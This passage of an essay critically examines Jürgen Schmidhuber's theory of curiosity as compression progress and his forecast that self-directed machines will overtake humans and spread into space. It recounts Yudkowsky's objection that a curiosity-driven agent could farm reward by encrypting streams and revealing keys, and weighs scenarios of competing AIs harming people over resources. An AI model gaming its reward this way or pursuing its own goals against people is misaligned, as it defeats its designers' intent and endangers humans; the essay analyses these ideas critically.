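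Other experiments support the main result. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more from it (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). In a study of 102 children playing a touchscreen game, the same group found that four-year-olds preferred activities that offered more learning progress (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 2024). Novelty also mattered in both studies.

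The definition of progress is also in dispute. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose counting any change in performance, so that an activity also attracts attention when someone gets worse at it, whereas Schmidhuber's formula would give a negative reward in that case. They call for new experiments to decide between the definitions.

### The physicist, the composer and the comedian

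In the talk, Schmidhuber applied the theory to three professions. It fits physicists best. Newton's law of gravity compresses the record of falling apples, and Einstein's general relativity saves further bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's law. But compression describes the result of a discovery, and a physicist who wants fame or a cure for a disease could reach the same result.

The composer has to find melodies that are neither too familiar nor too strange. Schmidhuber says that listeners won't choose a song they have just heard ten times in a row, or one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. He adds that people who have studied Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more. This fits the theory because training helps them hear the music's regularities, but it also fits other theories, since people who already like such music are more likely to study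 it. Many people still enjoy songs they have known by heart for decades, even though there should be little left to compress.

In comedy, the theory improves on the idea that surprise alone makes things funny. In the joke about the audience of one, the woman's request takes extra bits to encode at first, and the listener saves those bits on realising that she is the cleaner. An irrelevant reply could be just as surprising, but it would save no bits and get no laugh.

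Counting saved bits still doesn't fully explain why something is funny. A detective who works out that the only witness was the cleaner might save as many bits without being amused. The story also depends on the speaker's embarrassment. Another of Schmidhuber's examples is that living things are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Counting bits explains why the last word is unexpected, but it doesn't account for the expected word being rude.

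Schmidhuber sets feelings aside in his definition of beauty. He says that when someone loves a song because it recalls a first kiss, the pleasure comes from an external reward, which the definition does not cover. He also counts the praise and money that artists want as external rewards. A narrow definition is legitimate, but this one makes his claim about people hard to test, because a defender can call any pleasure that doesn't follow learning external.

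A fair test would measure learning separately from pleasure and see how much of the pleasure it predicts. In 2008 Schmidhuber proposed a test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they went, to see whether it peaked when they were improving fastest. The monster game was close to this, but its main analysis covered what people chose to do, which may differ from what they enjoyed. Compression progress is a plausible ingredient of art and humour, but the evidence so far doesn't support calling it the explanation.

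### If compression progress were the only goal

The best-known objection to giving a powerful agent such a drive came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on the risks of AI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, according to *unforeseen maximum*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research. He expected it to lead to science and art, but Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the agent could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

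An encrypted stream looks random and takes 1,000 bits to store until the agent receives the key. The agent then needs only a short rule to reproduce the stream. It saves almost all of the 1,000 bits without learning anything about the world, and can repeat this with a new key.

The trick keeps earning reward if the compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history, because every new key shortens that program again. If the compressor is a general method, it will soon include decryption. The old and new compressors will then do equally well on the same history, and the reward will stop. This is a defence against the trick, but the agent could get round it by spending its life inventing new kinds of code, so that its compressor always had something to learn.

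In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) generalises the point, arguing that no simple design is enough to secure a good outcome and that an AI would have to learn human values in detail. Schmidhuber co-edited the volume containing the paper.

The objection is weak against curiosity as a small bonus on top of a task, especially with a cap like the one in *CDE*. It is much stronger when curiosity is the main goal, and the noisy television example shows that even simple agents can find rewards their designers did not want. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes that understanding the past better can only help, and he expressly ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". He can't ignore it for the machines in his forecast, which set their own goals and leave for space.

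## The forecast that machines will overtake humans

### Cheaper computing

Schmidhuber said in Lausanne that a Swiss franc would buy 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power with each decade. He gave a factor of only 100 for the dollar, because it was losing value so fast. A factor of 1,000 for the franc and 100 for the dollar would require the dollar to lose nine tenths of its value against the franc in ten years, but it bought about as many francs in early 2022 as in early 2012.

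Schmidhuber has since settled on the lower figure, tenfold growth every five years. He gave that rate in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, and repeated it in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Even this is probably a little high. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which is equivalent to a factor of 54 in a decade. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 percent a year, or about 22 to 160 times in a decade, so a factor of 100 is still possible but 1,000 is not. Three years is a short period, but the rate is much the same over a longer one. Nvidia's recent GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. An earlier Epoch AI study found slower growth in graphics chips,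 equivalent to 10 to 28 times in a decade.

The computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold every year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved, because companies also spent far more money. In the talk, Schmidhuber extrapolated the price of computing but did not mention how much companies would spend on it.

### Faster than a brain

Nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs per second, so the claim that computers would soon be faster depends on which estimate is used. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the number, which mostly gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Schmidhuber allowed for more in the 2017 essay, writing that 10 billion brains together probably cannot exceed 10^30 meaningful operations per second, or 10^20 each.

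Epoch AI's figures imply that an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is in the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and 100,000 H100s would reach Schmidhuber's limit. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 15 times that limit. The claim has come true by either estimate, although these are peak speeds and real programs run slower.

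Schmidhuber later pushed back a bolder hardware forecast. In 2006 he expected that, if Moore's law held, single machines would approach the combined computing power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. By 2017 he expected cheap networks the size of one human cortex in about 25 years, and cheap computers with the power of all human brains a few decades after that. The milestone thus moved from before Omega to well after it. Even if a brain needs only 10^15 operations per second, matching 10 billion brains would take more than 6,000 data centres like Colossus 2.

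### The traffic-sign contest

Schmidhuber's best evidence that learning machines could already beat people was a contest at a neural network conference in 2011. Programs had to sort 12,630 photographs of German road signs into 43 types. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, who organised it, reported these results:

| Entrant | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, a committee of neural networks | 0.54% |
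| Best human | 0.78% |
| Average human | 1.16% |
| Next-best program, also a neural network | 1.69% |
| Third-best program, based on decision trees | 3.86% |

Schmidhuber described the result correctly, but the margin was small. His team's program got about 68 pictures wrong, and the best person got about 99 wrong. The organisers had picked that person from eight candidates after a trial on 500 pictures. The human average came from 32 people who each saw 400 pictures.

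The test conditions also favoured the program. People had to label small, often blurred pictures by clicking buttons, and Stallkamp and colleagues note that this was unfamiliar and unlike real traffic. More than 70 percent of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, where low resolution made the digits hard to read. More than 15 percent of the program's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which people find easy but which was so overexposed in some pictures that its yellow centre had almost vanished.

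In the contest, a network learned a narrow visual task from examples and did it better than people. The contest did not test whether the program could find a sign in a street scene or decide how to respond to it. Machines have since improved at the original task, and a later entry on the results page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which ran the contest, has an error rate of 0.29 percent.

### Solving everything in principle

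Schmidhuber needed the universal problem solvers to show that a machine could have general intelligence. The theorems behind them are real, but their guarantees are weak evidence of what anyone can build.

As a formula, AIXI's weighted mixture of explanations is:

ξ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

Each μ is one explanation, and w is its weight before any observations. Explanations that predict badly lose influence as evidence comes in. Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided some learner can achieve this. The condition excludes worlds in which one early mistake is fatal.

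Hutter also designed a search method that does run on a computer. It looks for programs that it can prove to be correct and fast, and its running time has this limit:

time ≤ (1 + ε) × time of the fastest program + constant

The number ε can be as small as one likes, and the constant does not grow with the size of the problem. But Schmidhuber concedes that the constant may be huge. If it were longer than the age of the universe, the method would be useless even though the theorem would still hold.

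The Gödel machine avoids such a fixed constant because it can rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful change exists, humans will not find one either. That is true of provable improvements, but engineers constantly adopt changes that have only done well in tests, and modern AI was developed this way.

None of these results includes an estimate of how much computing power would be enough. In the December 2025 revision of his AI history, Schmidhuber still calls such systems infeasible in practice and describes the networks that work as suboptimal and not very well understood.

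### His daughters' lifetimes

Schmidhuber's daughters are now about 26, so his forecast that they will spend much of their lives among smarter machines still has decades to come true. The strongest evidence that it will comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", and a proof-checking program confirmed the result. In November, Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems.

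On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. There are fast methods for computing the determinant, but the proofs show that computing the permanent requires a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the result in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) and notes that researchers considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in their field.

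A day later OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any such limit above n^2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Earlier that month an AI had proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) remarks in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that old problems are now "dropping like flies".

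Mathematics is a favourable field for machines, because a program can check a proof exactly. Humans still play a large part in AI work. Mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

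Machines lag further behind in the physical world. In the 2025 revision, Schmidhuber wrote that no AI-controlled robot can do what a plumber or even a capuchin monkey can do. In the 2017 essay he had expected AI to reach the level of a small animal first, then a monkey, and soon afterwards a human. Instead, machines proved famous theorems before they could do a plumber's work. Sloman's 2012 complaint about squirrels and nest-building birds therefore still applies to robots, but his other demand, that machines match an outstanding school pupil at mathematics, now looks very modest.

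Whether machines are already smarter than humans depends on how much weight one gives to manual skill. The best machines are arguably already better than humans at proving theorems. The forecast would fail only if progress stalled for decades, and no evidence as of late 2026 suggests that it will. Schmidhuber's claim about his daughters will probably come true.

### The politicians and the lily pond

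The complaint that hardly any politician had noticed is out of date. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, covers three major proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, though none is law.

Schmidhuber's comparison to water lilies fits this late burst of interest. If lilies double every day and fill a pond on day 30, they cover only an eighth of it on day 27. But the comparison doesn't work as a forecast, because neither performance per dollar nor training compute has a known level at which machines overtake people. The two also grow at different rates, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years and training compute every 5.2 months, so three doublings could take about five years or 16 months.

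### Did machines take his route?

Language models work partly as Schmidhuber described. Developers first train a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text, and this kind of prediction is compression. If the model gives the next word a probability of p, an ideal code takes −log₂ p bits to store it, so a word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Training lowers the average number of bits. Schmidhuber's compressor does the same, and he was right that this would lead to much more than smaller files.

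The controller, however, is meant to choose its own experiences, whereas a language model in the first stage of training reads what its developers give it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, but the rewards are mostly external, given for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct number or a valid proof. Curiosity bonuses are still optional, and the problems that made headlines in 2026 were ones that humans had been trying to solve for decades.

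Schmidhuber has long considered imitating humans the lesser route to machine intelligence. In 2024 he contrasted AIs that "slavishly imitate" humans with AIs that set their own goals, and said that those without this freedom would not become as smart. Imitative AIs have since progressed further than that contrast suggests. He could reply that they learned from an enormous supply of human text, and that no comparable supply of data exists for touch. He points out that babies learn by inventing their own experiments. If robots turn out to need to do the same, his theory of curiosity may still matter a great deal for physical work such as plumbing.

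In 2017 Schmidhuber was extrapolating the growth of LSTM, but today's language models mostly use a different kind of network, the Transformer, which processes the words of a text in parallel. He claims that the Transformer goes back to a network he published in 1991, but he did not single out this design in his forecasts.

### Robots in space

The talk has only one sentence on the spread of robots into space. In the 2025 revision, which cites the talk, Schmidhuber explains how it would happen. General-purpose robots would learn to operate every machine that people operate now, including those that mine metal, make parts and repair robots. The whole system could then copy itself without human help, which he calls a new kind of life.

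The machines would start on the Moon, where gravity is weak and there is no oxygen to corrode metal. Magnetic launchers could throw material into space from there. Mercury would come next because it has heavy metals and intense sunlight. Schmidhuber expects robots to take the planet apart and turn it into factories and solar-powered spacecraft. The machines would transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within tens of billions of years. Once receivers are in place, AIs could travel by radio as data.

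The idea of a self-copying industry is reasonable. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) likewise proposes a collection of factories and other machines, since a single device that copies itself like a bacterium would be close to magic. But that paper assumes probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light, which would need about 10 million years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years. Schmidhuber's timetable requires an average speed of roughly a quarter to half the speed of light, including stops to build new factories. Ten million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy, so slower probes would delay the expansion he forecasts without preventing it.

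If expansion is this easy, another civilization should have done it already. Schmidhuber once wondered whether AIs had made the dark regions between clusters of galaxies, and later whether they were behind dark matter, but he gave up both ideas. He now thinks Earth may be the first planet in its observable past to start such an expansion. That is possible, but the sky would look just as empty if expansion were much harder than he believes. The plan also depends entirely on robots that can do a plumber's job, which he says do not exist.

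### Would they leave people alone?

Schmidhuber expects few conflicts between humans and such machines. He argues that people and animals care most about those who share their goals, as chief executives do about other chief executives and goats about other goats. He therefore expects very smart AIs to be interested mainly in each other. In his view, curious AIs will also want to protect life, at least while they don't fully understand it. Space also offers them far more resources than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He predicts that there will be many competing AIs with different goals, so a single machine with an absurd aim would have little success.

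His comparison with ants works against him. People don't hate ants, but they still build roads over their nests. Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI indifferent to people could still harm them, because it may have a use for the matter they are made of or depend on. Schmidhuber himself says that AIs will go wherever they find the resources to build more and bigger AIs. The first mines and factories will be on Earth, so any conflict over resources would probably begin before the machines leave. Sparing Earth later would mean giving up very little, but they would still need a reason to do it.

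Curiosity might give machines a reason to preserve humans, but only for a while. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Godel Machines, Meta-Learning, and LSTMs*, Schmidhuber said that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, as his theory implies. Curious machines might also harm humans, as biologists dissect the mice that fascinate them, and might need only a few humans to study.

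Competition makes the problem worse. In 2012, the year of the talk, Schmidhuber wrote that physics and the supply of resources would decide which goals help AIs to multiply. When asked which values are good, he answered that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". If so, an AI that sets aside land and energy for humans could lose to one that does not. Competition could also eliminate curiosity about life whenever that curiosity doesn't help an AI compete. So if competition protects people from a single absurd machine, it also removes much of the protection that curiosity was supposed to give.

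Schmidhuber's most convincing reassurance is about the near future. In 2024 he said that most AI research aims to make products people want to buy, which favours AI that is good for them. But this applies only to AIs that people own and direct, and he expects the most important AIs to set their own goals.

### The advice to be content

In the talk, Schmidhuber advised people to be content as a stepping stone, but he gave no argument for this. Someone can accept his forecast without accepting the advice. He repeated the advice in 2017, when he called humanity an important step and added "But that's OK", again without giving a reason.

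In his 1999 book *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's children. Parents usually hope that their children will do more than they did, and few would call their own lives a failure if that happened. On this view, people can be proud of the machines they created and help them develop, even if the machines eventually take their place.

Children inherit the ability to feel and much of what they care about from their parents, but machines that overtake humans might inherit neither. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technical marvels in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from them. Such a society could be as complex as Schmidhuber wants and still contain nothing of value. Yudkowsky's argument about complex values raises a similar worry, that a future shaped by goals unlike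 ours may lack most of what makes life worth living even if someone is there to experience it.

Schmidhuber's reply to Bostrom is his 2024 claim that his laboratory had built simple conscious machines as early as 1991. He argues that a machine that learns to predict its surroundings will also form an internal model of itself, because it is always present in them, and that when it uses this model to plan, it is thinking about itself. This may be a fair account of self-representation, but it doesn't show that the machine feels anything, and the case for humans making way for machines depends on machines having feelings. He has no comparable reply about values, because he leaves it to the survivors to determine them.

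The advice also fits badly with the 2025 revision, in which Schmidhuber concludes that humans bear "a great deal of responsibility" for the future of the entire universe if Earth really is the first planet to launch such an expansion. He adds, "Let's not mess this up."
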